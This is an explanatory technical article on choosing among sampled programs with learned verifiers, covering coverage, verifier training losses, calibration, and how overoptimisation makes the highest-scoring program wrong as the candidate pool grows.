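# Choosing among sampled programs with a learned verifier, and how running tests limits its errors

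## Sampling many programs and choosing one

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better programs from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N programs for the same task, a scoring procedure ranks them, and the highest-scoring program becomes the answer. Repetition helps because the model draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, using the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. Two runs on the same task therefore usually produce different programs, and a model that fails on the first run may succeed on a later one.

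Strong systems also sample programs and choose among them. At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, GPT-5 and an experimental OpenAI model wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit, according to a company statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. The first submission was correct on eleven of the twelve problems. The hardest problem took nine submissions, so the experimental model chose a wrong program eight times.

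### The parts of the system

The *generator* is the language model that writes the programs, and a *candidate* is a complete program it writes for a task. One source of evidence for choosing among candidates is a *learned verifier* (also called a reward model, outcome reward model or ranker), a second model trained on programs known to be correct or incorrect. The verifier reads the task and a candidate and returns a score, which is higher when the candidate looks more likely to be correct. It does not run the program, so its score is a prediction.

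Programs, unlike essays, can be tested by running them. A test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, divide the tests for each task into two groups. The system may run the *public tests* any number of times during its search. The *private tests* stay hidden until the search is over, and they alone determine whether the final program counts as correct. Running a candidate on the public tests produces *execution feedback*, which includes which tests passed, which failed, what the program printed, and any error messages.

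In the µCode system, the generator writes five candidate programs, the learned verifier scores them, and the system runs the top-scoring one on the public tests. The search stops if that program passes. Otherwise, the generator receives the failed program and the execution feedback, then writes five more. Each round of sampling, choosing and testing is a *turn*, and µCode allows three. The last program chosen then goes to the private tests.

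The private tests are hidden during selection because a system with access to them could try its candidates one after another until one passed, which would leave no selection problem to study. A real user seldom has such tests. The examples in a task description cover a few inputs, but the program has to work on all the others. Some benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) come without a division into public and private tests, so researchers have to make one. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) did this for BigCodeBench in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, using a fixed rule to split each task's tests into a visible part for selection and a held-out part for the final verdict. In this literature, "correct" nearly always means "passes the private tests", which is only a good approximation to real correctness because tests can be incomplete or mistaken.

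### Coverage

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct. Suppose that the generator solves a given task with probability p on each try, and that the tries are independent. One candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p. All N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. So

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.2, a single candidate is correct 20% of the time. Coverage, the probability that at least one candidate is correct, is 67% with five candidates, 89% with ten and 99% with twenty.

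The formula holds for one task. Applying it to the average success rate over a whole benchmark overestimates coverage, because tasks differ in difficulty. Take two tasks, one with p = 0.4 and the other with p = 0. The average is again 0.2, but ten candidates cover the first task 99% of the time and the second never, so average coverage is about 50% instead of 89%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics word problems. The model's average solve rate is 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates of the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

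More sampling does not help on a task the generator has no chance of solving. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show that as the number of candidates N grows, coverage converges to the share of tasks with p above zero, which may be well below 100%. In their main experiment, going from eight candidates to sixteen raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%, but they point out that a plateau at finite N does not prove that the generator cannot solve the remaining tasks.

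To measure coverage, researchers usually draw one large pool of candidates and use it to estimate how often a smaller pool would contain a correct program. Suppose a generator writes ten candidates and two are correct. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten, 56 contain no correct program, so the estimate for five candidates is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The average of this estimate over tasks is called pass@k, where k is the number of candidates. Some papers call it "oracle" accuracy, because it is the score a selector would get if it always recognised a correct candidate when there was one.

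The best-known measurements are in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which sampled up to 10,000 times per problem. Gemma-2B, a very small model, covered 0.02% of the competition problems in the CodeContests benchmark with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, where the task is to fix a reported bug in a real software project, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

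Extra candidates also add less running time than their number suggests. When a model serves a single user, much of the time goes into moving its weights from memory to the processor, and candidates generated in parallel share those transfers. Galanti and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters and eight tries practically matched one with 32 billion parameters and a single try on one coding benchmark (77.8% against 77.9%) and beat it on three others, while running 1.3 to 5.9 times faster. Public tests chose which of the smaller model's programs to score, so it got no credit for a correct program that wasn't chosen.

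### Having a correct program and picking it

A user gets one program, and coverage says nothing about which one. Iyengar writes the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists).

The first factor, coverage, rises with N more or less automatically. The second depends on the selector and may fall as the pool grows.

On MATH, Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of their practical selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Using the samples they released, Iyengar puts majority voting at about 43% while coverage reaches 98%.

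Majority voting stops improving because it returns the most common final answer. If 1% of the samples give the correct answer, 12, and 30% give 15, then drawing a hundred times as many samples leaves those proportions unchanged, and 15 still wins. Voting succeeds only when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, whereas coverage requires just one correct sample. A learned verifier can in principle pick out a lone correct answer, but the one Brown and colleagues tried also levelled off at around 100 samples.

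Brown and colleagues checked whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, with no valid reasoning for a selector to recognise. They read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers on GSM8K, an easier set of school problems, and judged more than 90% of it to be valid. At least on GSM8K, then, the selectors missed correct answers that mostly had valid reasoning behind them.

These models are old, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The gap matters more here, and it also appears with code and with newer generators, though its size varies a lot. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew 64 programs per task and chose among them with model-written tests. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano make eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. Language models then discarded the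 patches they judged bad and compared the rest in pairs. Neither selector is a learned verifier of the µCode kind, but the gap is calculated the same way.

| Tasks and generator | Candidates | One sample | Chosen program | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short Python functions), DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B; He and colleagues | 64 | 64.5% | 72.9% | 94.3% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B; He and colleagues | 64 | 83.7% | 85.8% | 90.5% |
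| LiveCodeBench (more recent programming problems), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B; He and colleagues | 64 | 52.1% | 75.7% | 88.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano; Sunkaraneni and colleagues | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% |

For GPT-5.4 nano, the selector achieved 78% of the possible gain from one-sample accuracy up to full coverage. The share was 65% for the LiveCodeBench row and only 28% for DeepSeek-Coder. The remaining failures call for different remedies. Of the tasks that the GPT-5.4 nano system got wrong, 89% had no correct patch among the eight, so a perfect selector would have helped with only the other 11%. Most of DeepSeek-Coder's failures were selection errors. The selector passed over a correct program on 21% of all tasks, while another 6% had no correct program in the pool. A single accuracy figure does not show this difference, which is why the review *When does a scaling result justify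 a different allocation?* (2026) argues for separately measuring coverage, the accuracy of selection when a correct candidate exists, and the accuracy of the returned answer.

*Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) includes random selection as a baseline. The task was decompilation, the recovery of readable source code from a compiled program, with 100 candidates per input. Across four set-ups, coverage ranged from 75.7% to 92.7%, and random selection scored 16.3 to 33.4 percentage points lower. In the set-up with the highest coverage, the best selector that did not run the code used the probability that the generator had assigned to each candidate. It scored 73.3%, about five points above random selection and about nineteen below coverage.

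Sunkaraneni and colleagues use a simple construction to prove that sampling cannot close the gap by itself. Suppose there are M possible answers, all correct except one, and a generator produces each with equal probability regardless of which one is bad. When M is large, nearly every sample is correct. But the samples have the same distribution whichever answer is bad, so a selector that uses only the samples cannot tell the bad answer from a good one, however many samples it has. That information has to come from another source, such as a test run, a type checker, or a reviewer that knows something about the task.

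### Splitting a pile

A very small task is enough to show all of this at work. Someone splits n items into two piles as evenly as possible, and the program must return the size of the smaller pile. For 10 items the answer is 5, and for 7 items it is 3. Suppose that the generator writes three candidates in Python:

- `n/2` is ordinary division. For 7 items it returns 3.5, so it is wrong for every odd n.
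- `int(n/2)` divides and then drops the fraction. It returns 3 for 7 items, and it is right for any n that a person is likely to try.
- `n//2` is whole-number division, and it is correct for every n.

The fault in the middle candidate is hard to see. `n/2` produces a floating-point number, which stores a limited number of binary digits (52 for the fraction, according to mathspp's *precision of python floats*). This format cannot represent every whole number above `2**53`, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992. For n = `2**54 + 2`, half is `2**53 + 1`, which has no exact floating-point form. Python rounds it to `2**53`, so `int(n/2)` is one too small. `n//2` gives the correct result because it uses only whole-number arithmetic.

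Since `n//2` is in the pool, coverage is satisfied, but the user may not receive that program. A learned verifier could easily prefer `int(n/2)`, which looks careful because it spells out the conversion to a whole number, and which agrees with the correct program on almost every input anyone would write down. Public tests with n = 4 and n = 10 would not eliminate it. They would not even eliminate `n/2`, because Python treats 2.0 and 2 as equal. A test with n = 7 would eliminate `n/2`, but only a test with a huge n would also eliminate `int(n/2)`. This raises the questions of when a high score is misleading and how much of the resulting harm tests prevent.

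## How a learned verifier is trained to score programs

To build a learned verifier, researchers sample programs for tasks that already have good tests, run the tests to label each program correct or incorrect, and train a model to predict the labels. The verifier runs no tests when it scores a program, so it can be used on new tasks, including those with few tests or none.

### Collecting labelled programs

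Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe a typical training procedure in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote 128 programs for each training problem. The researchers ran every program on the problem's tests and counted it as correct only if it passed all of them. They left out programs with syntax errors, since the generator might have reached its length limit halfway through a line. They then drew up to six pairs per problem from the remaining programs, each with one correct and one incorrect program. The data came from about 4,700 competition problems and 7,300 school mathematics problems.

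Errors in the tests carry over into the labels. If no test in the pile-splitting task uses a huge n, `int(n/2)` is labelled correct and the verifier learns to score it highly. Tests can also be too strict. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for repairs to real software projects and discarded every task that no attempt had passed, because these failures usually came from an unfair test or a vague task description.

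Most verifiers start as language models. Jain and colleagues gave their µCode verifier a last layer that outputs a single score instead of next-token probabilities. That layer starts with random weights, and the rest of the verifier starts as a copy of the Llama model that also serves as the generator. The verifier's input does not include the generator's earlier attempts at the task.

Scoring a program takes one pass through the model, so the time needed depends on the program's length, not on how long its tests run. On CodeContests, Orlanski and colleagues measured about 23 programs per second for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with three per second for running the full tests on similarly priced hardware. They labeled whole programs, although some verifiers for mathematical reasoning learn from a label on every step. Step labels are expensive to collect, and scoring each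 step separately would give up much of the speed.

### Cross-entropy and pairwise losses

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that is larger when the predictions are worse. The standard loss for yes-or-no labels is *binary cross-entropy*. Write x for the task, y for the program, r for its label (1 if correct, 0 if not) and R(x, y) for the verifier's score, which here has to lie between 0 and 1. Then

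L = −E[ r log R(x, y) + (1 − r) log(1 − R(x, y)) ],

where E is the average over the labelled programs and log is the natural logarithm. The first term applies to correct programs and the second to incorrect ones. An incorrect program with a score of 0.1 adds a loss of 0.11, and one with a score of 0.9 adds 2.30. (The µCode paper prints the second term as −(1 − r) log R(x, y). This must be a slip, because the loss on an incorrect program would then fall without limit as its score approached zero.)

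The *Bradley-Terry loss* uses pairs. For a correct program y⁺ and an incorrect program y⁻ written for the same task, it is

L = −E[ log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)) ], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The score can now be any number. The loss is 0.13 if the correct program scores 2 points higher than the incorrect one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if the correct program scores 2 points lower.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two programs' scores, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same loss as 105 and 103. Both pairs also lead to the same choice. Best-of-N never compares programs written for different tasks, so the scores don't need to reflect how hard a task is.

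Cross-entropy rewards a verifier for knowing how often programs for each task are correct, even if it can't tell those programs apart. Suppose two tasks have equally many samples, and 90% of the programs for the first are correct but only 10% for the second. A verifier could give 0.9 to every program for the first task and 0.1 to every program for the second. Its average cross-entropy would be 0.33, much lower than the 0.69 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. But it would be useless for selection, because all the candidates for a task would tie. Its Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.69, the same as for a verifier that had learned nothing.

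Jain and colleagues expected the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss to be easier to optimise. They trained one verifier with each of the two losses on programs from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, then had both choose among N new programs from that model. The Bradley-Terry verifier chose better on MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, and on HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+. The experiment was small, with only 374 training problems.

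The pairwise loss also has drawbacks. A task whose samples are all correct or all incorrect provides no pairs, and the resulting scores are not probabilities. This loss is uncommon in verifiers for software agents. Among the trained verifiers that *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) surveys, ten learn by predicting the next token, a form of cross-entropy, and one uses the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss.

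*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains its verifier with a loss that has three terms. The first is the cross-entropy on the pass-or-fail label. The second adds a penalty whenever a passing program scores less than 0.2 above a failing one for the same task, which keeps the verifier from giving nearly everything the same score. The third trains it to name the type of failure, such as a timeout, a failed assertion or a bad import.

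Verifiers have been trained to predict the type of failure since 2022. That year, in *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues trained a verifier to predict one of four outcomes for a program: a compile error, a runtime error, a failed test or a pass. When every candidate failed the example tests, a related model with only pass and fail labels picked the most promising ones for repair. Inala and colleagues also developed "fault-aware" rankers that year, which learn to predict the kind of error a program will produce.

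### What the verifier gets to see

The verifiers for µCode and CodeRL have to infer a program's behavior from its text. Running the program often takes little compute, and its output can be included in the verifier's input even when nobody knows the correct output.

*LEVER* (Ni, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) trained a verifier for database queries, mathematics problems and short Python programs. The verifier takes the task, the program and its output, and estimates the probability that the program is correct. The output often contains a strong clue, such as a list where the question asked for a number. The researchers labeled each training program by comparing its output with the known correct one. They averaged the loss within each task first, so that tasks with many different programs would not dominate training.

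LEVER multiplies the verifier's probability for each program by the generator's probability for it, then adds up the products of all programs with the same output. In one example, the question is how many students in a class are between 20 and 30 years old. The generator's most probable query, at 0.35, returns a list of names. The verifier gives it 0.15, so its product is 0.05. Two other queries both return 5, with generator probabilities of 0.27 and 0.13 and verifier probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95. Their products add up to 0.27 × 0.85 + 0.13 × 0.95 = 0.35, which is higher than 0.05, so LEVER answers 5.

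With OpenAI's Codex as the generator, LEVER improved accuracy by 4.6% to 10.9% over simply discarding programs that crashed and choosing the most probable of the rest. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026), which studies a language for describing circuits, objects to LEVER's design, arguing that a verifier given execution results comes to depend on them. Its method keeps the verifier's judgement and the execution results separate until the final ranking, and combining them earlier gave worse results in its experiments.

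Software agents produce much more than a program. An agent opens files, runs commands, edits code and finally submits a patch, and the record of all this can run to tens of thousands of tokens or more. The SWE-RM verifier reads the whole record along with the patch, then answers whether the agent solved the task. Its score is the probability of YES as a share of the two permitted answers:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

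A verifier can score the record of an attempt only if the record fits in its input. Shum and colleagues found that a limit of 32,000 tokens let them score only 12.5% of the records, while a limit of 256,000 tokens let them score all of them. When the verifier chose one patch from 32 attempts, the longer limit raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 67.4% to 74.4%.

The verifier can also write out an analysis before giving its verdict. Hu and Chong had a stronger model compare successful and failed attempts at the same task and explain the difference. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 of these explanations, then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that agreed with the tests. Accuracy on new records rose from 57% before training to 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning.

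About 66% of the test records were successes, so a verifier that always answered YES would have been right about as often as the fine-tuned model. The untrained model came close to doing this, recognising only 51 of 14,704 failures. The final model recognised 64% of the failures and either passed the rest or gave no usable verdict on them. Hu and Chong measured only these verdicts and did not use the model to choose among attempts.

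In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to predict a test report. The verifier reasons about the patch, writes down which tests would pass or fail, and ends with a 1 if it predicts that all the required tests would pass and a 0 if not. The patch's score is the average of three such predictions. With 4,000 training examples, accuracy was 71.2% with written reasoning and 57.8% without it. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 55.0% of the tasks with one candidate and 68.2% when the verifier chose among eight. Two earlier verifiers reached about 59.5% with eight candidates.

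The SWE-World verifier had a large advantage in achieving that gain, because its input includes the reference fix and the tests that decide whether the patch is correct. It can compare each candidate with a known solution, which nobody has for a bug that is still open. The result shows that a model can replace a slow test run when the tests and a correct fix are available, for example while training an agent. It is only weak evidence of how well such a verifier would choose patches for new bugs. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the same verifier to choose among patches, so the same caution applies there.

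### Why best-of-N gains are not enough

Shum and colleagues argue that the obvious way to evaluate a verifier, measuring how much it improves best-of-N, misses a lot. They trained two verifiers, A and B, which improved best-of-N by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. They then used each one as the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent becomes more likely to repeat attempts that score highly. The agent improved steadily with verifier A, but training collapsed with verifier B.

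Two other measures did tell them apart. The first is *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation, and A's was 0.095 higher than B's. The second is *calibration*, which is good when the scores match the actual success rates. If attempts with a score of 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the verifier is badly calibrated. To measure this, Shum and colleagues sort the attempts by score into ten bins and compute

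calibration error = Σ (share of attempts in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average score in the bin|.

B's error was about three times A's.

Best-of-N selection uses only the highest-scoring program, so once a verifier ranks a correct program first, the order of the others doesn't matter. Dividing every score by ten would ruin the verifier's calibration but change none of its choices. In reinforcement learning, however, every attempt's score affects the next update. If a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one, the update reinforces the failure more strongly.

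The experiment does not show which weakness caused the collapse, because B was worse than A on both measures. Their training data also differed. B's came from one source and had four failures for every success, while A's came from several sources and had two successes for every failure.

High AUC and good calibration are not enough for selection either. The verifier that scored programs only by how hard each of the two tasks was is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the programs it scores at 0.9 are correct and 10% of those at 0.1. Its AUC over both tasks together is 0.90, counting a tie as half. But it chooses no better than chance, because it gives every program for a task the same score. Shum and colleagues also compute AUC over all tasks together, so part of a high value may come from separating easy tasks from hard ones. Best-of-N accuracy is therefore still needed as a measure.

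A and B were about equally good for picking the best of several candidates. Calibration matters when the score is used for something else, such as deciding whether a program is safe to accept or whether to sample more.

More training data improved every measure. A verifier trained on 500 records had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 records, choosing from more candidates could lower accuracy, because a single failing program with a much too high score can be chosen over a correct one. Beyond about 25,000 records, best-of-N accuracy improved little, though the scores continued to separate successes from failures more clearly.

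### Keeping up with the generator

A verifier learns to recognise the mistakes in its training data. If most of the wrong programs there crash, the verifier can do well by spotting code that is likely to crash. This no longer helps once a better generator stops writing such code and makes subtler mistakes.

Jain and colleagues compared two verifiers on candidate programs from the trained µCode generator. One verifier was trained on programs from the original Llama model, and the other on programs from the µCode generator itself. The second verifier did better by up to 4.3%, depending on the number of candidates.

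SWE-RM's results are less clear. For two generators, Shum and colleagues compared training the verifier on the generator's own records with training it on records from Claude Sonnet 4, a different company's model. The generator's own records gave slightly higher best-of-N accuracy, 58.6% against 58.2% for the first generator and 71.0% against 70.6% for the second, a difference of two tasks out of 500 each time. A mixture gave the highest AUC for both generators but the lowest best-of-N accuracy for the second, 70.2%. The generator's own programs therefore belong in the training data, but programs from other models may help the verifier generalise. Cao and He avoid stale data by updating the verifier and the generator together on the same freshly tested programs.

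### Training the generator on the verifier's choices

µCode also uses the verifier to improve the generator. Its training loop has four steps:

1. The generator attempts each training task over several turns. The system stores every program with its execution feedback and its label.
2. The verifier trains on all the programs stored so far.
3. For each task, the verifier scores the stored programs, and the highest-scoring one becomes the target.
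4. The generator trains to write this target from every stored point in its attempts at the task, including points that come right after a failed program.

Jain and colleagues ran the loop twice, starting from the original model each time. The fourth step relies on a property they call *one-step recoverability*. Whether a program is correct depends only on the task and the program itself, so the generator can recover from any failed attempt by writing a correct program next. It can therefore learn by imitation, without working out which early move led to a later success. They prove that the imitator's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the number of turns, whereas it can grow with the square of that number in tasks where an early mistake can't be undone.

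The verifier may choose an incorrect program as the target, even though the labels already identify which stored programs are correct. Jain and colleagues therefore tried three versions of the loop with the 1-billion-parameter model, taking the targets from the verifier, from the known-correct programs, or from both. The verifier's targets gave the best results on MBPP. On HumanEval they did about as well as the combination, which beat the known-correct programs alone.

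The researchers' explanation is that the verifier's targets teach the generator to write high-scoring programs, and so to recover better after each round of feedback. Another possible reason is that the verifier's scores rank correct programs against one another, which correctness labels cannot do, and the scores may be higher for typical, clearly written solutions that are easier to imitate. The verifier can also supply a target for a task that the generator never solved, and a nearly correct program may be better training material than none. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

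A further possibility is that the generator learns to suit the verifier that chooses among its programs. The MBPP results from the main comparison fit this. With five candidates per turn, selected using the public tests and the verifier, the small µCode model scored 50.7%, compared with 48.5% for the original model and 47.9% for a model trained only on attempts that had ended in a correct program. With one candidate per turn, µCode scored 37.9%, slightly below the original model's 38.9%. On HumanEval, however, µCode scored higher than the original model even with one candidate, at 35.4% against 29.3%.

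µCode's advantage over training on successful attempts mostly disappeared with the larger, 8-billion-parameter model. With five candidates per turn, µCode scored 68.8% on MBPP and 62.2% on HumanEval, compared with 68.6% and 63.2% for training on successful attempts.

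## Why the highest-scoring program can be wrong

A program can get the top score because it is correct or because the verifier overestimates it, and best-of-N selection doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose that one candidate is correct and scores 0.8, and that each wrong candidate has an independent 2% chance of scoring higher. The correct program has the top score 83% of the time among nine wrong candidates, but only 14% of the time among 99. The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but a single wrong program scoring above 0.8 is enough to make best-of-N pick a wrong program, and the larger pool has eleven times as many wrong candidates.

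A bigger pool usually contains more correct programs, and some of those also score high by chance. The effect of extra candidates therefore depends on how the scores of correct and wrong programs are distributed, especially among the highest scores.

### The Gaussian case

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out a simple version. Each candidate has a true quality G and a score P. Both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between them. Then

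G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is the part of the quality that the score says nothing about. Z averages 0 and is independent of P. Best-of-N chooses by P alone, so the Z of the chosen candidate still averages 0, which leaves

E[G of the chosen candidate] = ρ × E[highest of N scores].

The expected highest score is a standard quantity. With a perfect verifier (ρ = 1), it is also the expected quality.

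| Candidates | Expected top score | Expected quality, ρ = 0.8 | Expected quality, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 |

With ρ = 0.5, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the top score by 1.70 but the winner's true quality by only 0.85. The overestimate grows as N increases. Multiplying each score by ρ would remove it, since ρP is the expected quality of a candidate that scores P, but the ranking would stay the same, so the same candidate would win.

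More candidates can make up for a weak verifier's errors. Matching a perfect verifier that has N candidates takes about N^(1/ρ²) when N is very large, but this approximation is poor for small pools. At ρ = 0.5, it gives 10,000 candidates to match 10, while the exact calculation gives about 570. That is the number needed to raise the expected top score from 1.54, its value for 10 candidates, to 1.54/0.5 = 3.08.

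This model predicts a slower increase but no decrease, because the expected top score rises with N, and so does ρ times that score as long as ρ is positive.

When the model's assumptions don't hold, the correlation ρ can be a poor guide to the quality of the chosen program. Stretching the top of the score scale changes ρ but not the order of the candidates, so it can't affect the choice. When Reddy and Karmakar had a language model score Python programs without running them, its scores correlated only weakly with the test results (about 0.12). Yet with 32 candidates per problem, the chosen programs were about 74% as good as the best ones available. Predicting this percentage from the order of the scores gave a median error of 4 percentage points per problem, compared with 79 when predicting it from ρ.

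### Precision at the top of the range

Programs are usually graded as correct or wrong, and then success can fall as N grows. Iyengar gives an exact formula for independent candidates. Sort the scores into bins, from lowest to highest. Let F_b be the share of candidates in bin b or a lower one, and let c_b be the bin's *precision*, the share of its programs that are correct. The top scorer lands in bin b when all N candidates are in bin b or lower, but not all of them are lower. So

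P(success) = Σ (F_b^N − F_{b−1}^N) × c_b, summed over the bins.

Take a verifier whose very highest scores are unreliable:

| Score | Share of candidates | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 20% |
| Middle | 19% | 80% |
| Low | 80% | 10% |

A single candidate is correct 23% of the time. With 15 candidates, the highest-scoring one is correct 69% of the time, because the pool usually contains a middle-scoring program but seldom a high-scoring one. The success rate falls to 42% with 100 candidates and 20% with 1,000, which is worse than not selecting at all. A pool of 1,000 almost always contains a high-scoring program, and four out of five high-scoring programs are wrong.

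As N grows, the success rate of best-of-N approaches the fraction of programs in the top bin that are correct. This fraction can be higher or lower than the fraction correct across a wider range of scores. In the example, only 20% of programs in the high bin are correct, while a program picked at random from the middle and high bins together would be correct 77% of the time. If 95% of the high bin were correct, best-of-N would approach 95%.

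An ordinary evaluation could easily miss the problem. This verifier's AUC is still 0.80 because the high bin is too small to affect it much.

The same reasoning works for continuous scores. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, H(y) the share that score below y, and Y the score of a random correct program. One particular candidate is correct with probability p, and it then beats the other N − 1 with probability H(Y)^(N−1). Any of the N could be the winner, so

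P(success) = N p E[H(Y)^(N−1)].

As the number of sampled programs, N, grows, the highest score moves toward the upper end of the verifier's range. The probability that the selected program is correct then approaches the fraction of programs scoring near that end that are correct, provided that this fraction approaches a limit as the score rises.

Whether the highest-scoring program is likely to be correct depends on the tails of the score distributions. Suppose half of all candidates are correct, and scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 for correct programs and 0 for wrong ones. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the probability that a program is correct keeps rising with its score and approaches 100%. If the wrong programs instead have a standard deviation of 1.5, they account for nearly all the extreme scores, even though correct programs still score higher on average.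 A program that scores 2 is then correct 69% of the time, compared with 37% for one that scores 4 and less than 2% for one that scores 6.

In real data, Iyengar found that choosing the highest-scoring candidate beat other selection methods on some benchmarks and lost on another. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 repair attempts solved 4.4 percentage points more tasks than picking among attempts that scored above the best of three fixed cut-offs. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the answer with the highest combined score from many weak verifiers was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer with the highest combined score was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for selection with a single judge call per answer.

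It is hard to predict from a small trial whether sampling more programs will improve or worsen a verifier's choices, because few of the trial's samples have extreme scores. Iyengar used six attempts per repair task to forecast success with 16. The forecast was a few points too high using the measured tails of the score distribution, and 7 points too low using Gaussian tails.

Verifier errors can greatly reduce accuracy even when they are random rather than concentrated among the top-scoring answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) uses 32 answers from a small model to each of 512 GSM8K questions. A perfect yes-or-no verifier picks a correct answer 77.2% of the time, which equals coverage. Flipping a random 10% of its verdicts lowers this to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowers it to 28.7%, not far above the 20.9% for a random answer. The damage is worst on hard questions.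 If only one of the 32 answers is correct, flipping 10% of the verdicts leaves about three wrong answers marked correct, and a yes-or-no verdict can't distinguish them from the right one.

### The first careful measurement

*Overoptimisation* is selecting so hard on an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers had often seen this happen, but it was hard to measure carefully because collecting enough human judgements of the selected answers was expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues trained smaller verifiers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on that model's preferences and used them to choose among a language model's answers to everyday instructions. They then graded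 the chosen answers with the 6-billion-parameter model.

As the number of candidates grew, the grades first rose and then fell, while the verifier's own scores continued to rise. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the output away from what the generator normally writes. For best-of-N it is ln N − (N − 1)/N. With d as its square root, the improvement in true quality followed

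R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each verifier. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β.

The distance d grows very slowly with the number of candidates. It is 1.18 for 10 candidates, 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000, so a fall may appear only after a great deal of sampling. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still held when they tested it with 60,000.

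In the Gaussian model, the expected top score is roughly proportional to d when N is large. The αd term therefore matches the slower climb the model predicts, but the model can't explain the −βd² term. Gao and colleagues make the same point with a version in which the score equals true quality plus independent Gaussian noise. In that version, true quality always rises with the score, so the fall they observed must have another cause, such as noise with a different distribution or features that stop indicating quality at extreme values.

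Larger verifiers and more training data both improved the answers and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the verifiers barely beat chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same d for both.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how the achievable gain depends on the amount of training data. Suppose that the verifier learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, that each answer has a probability q of being usable for a new prompt, and that true quality varies with standard deviation σ. They prove that, with a KL divergence of at most K, no selection method can gain more on average than

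σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2qM)}).

The second limit comes from the number of answers the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they give no information about any others. A selector can therefore do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2qM usable answers among these. Since K is about ln N − 1 for best-of-N, increasing N much beyond the order of qM doesn't raise the limit. Going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

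Real verifiers can do better than the model assumes, because they generalise from one program to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues still found that gains closely followed the predicted square root of log M, with an R² of 97% to 99%. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained verifiers with up to 4 billion parameters on as many as 300,000 comparisons.

### Experiments with programs

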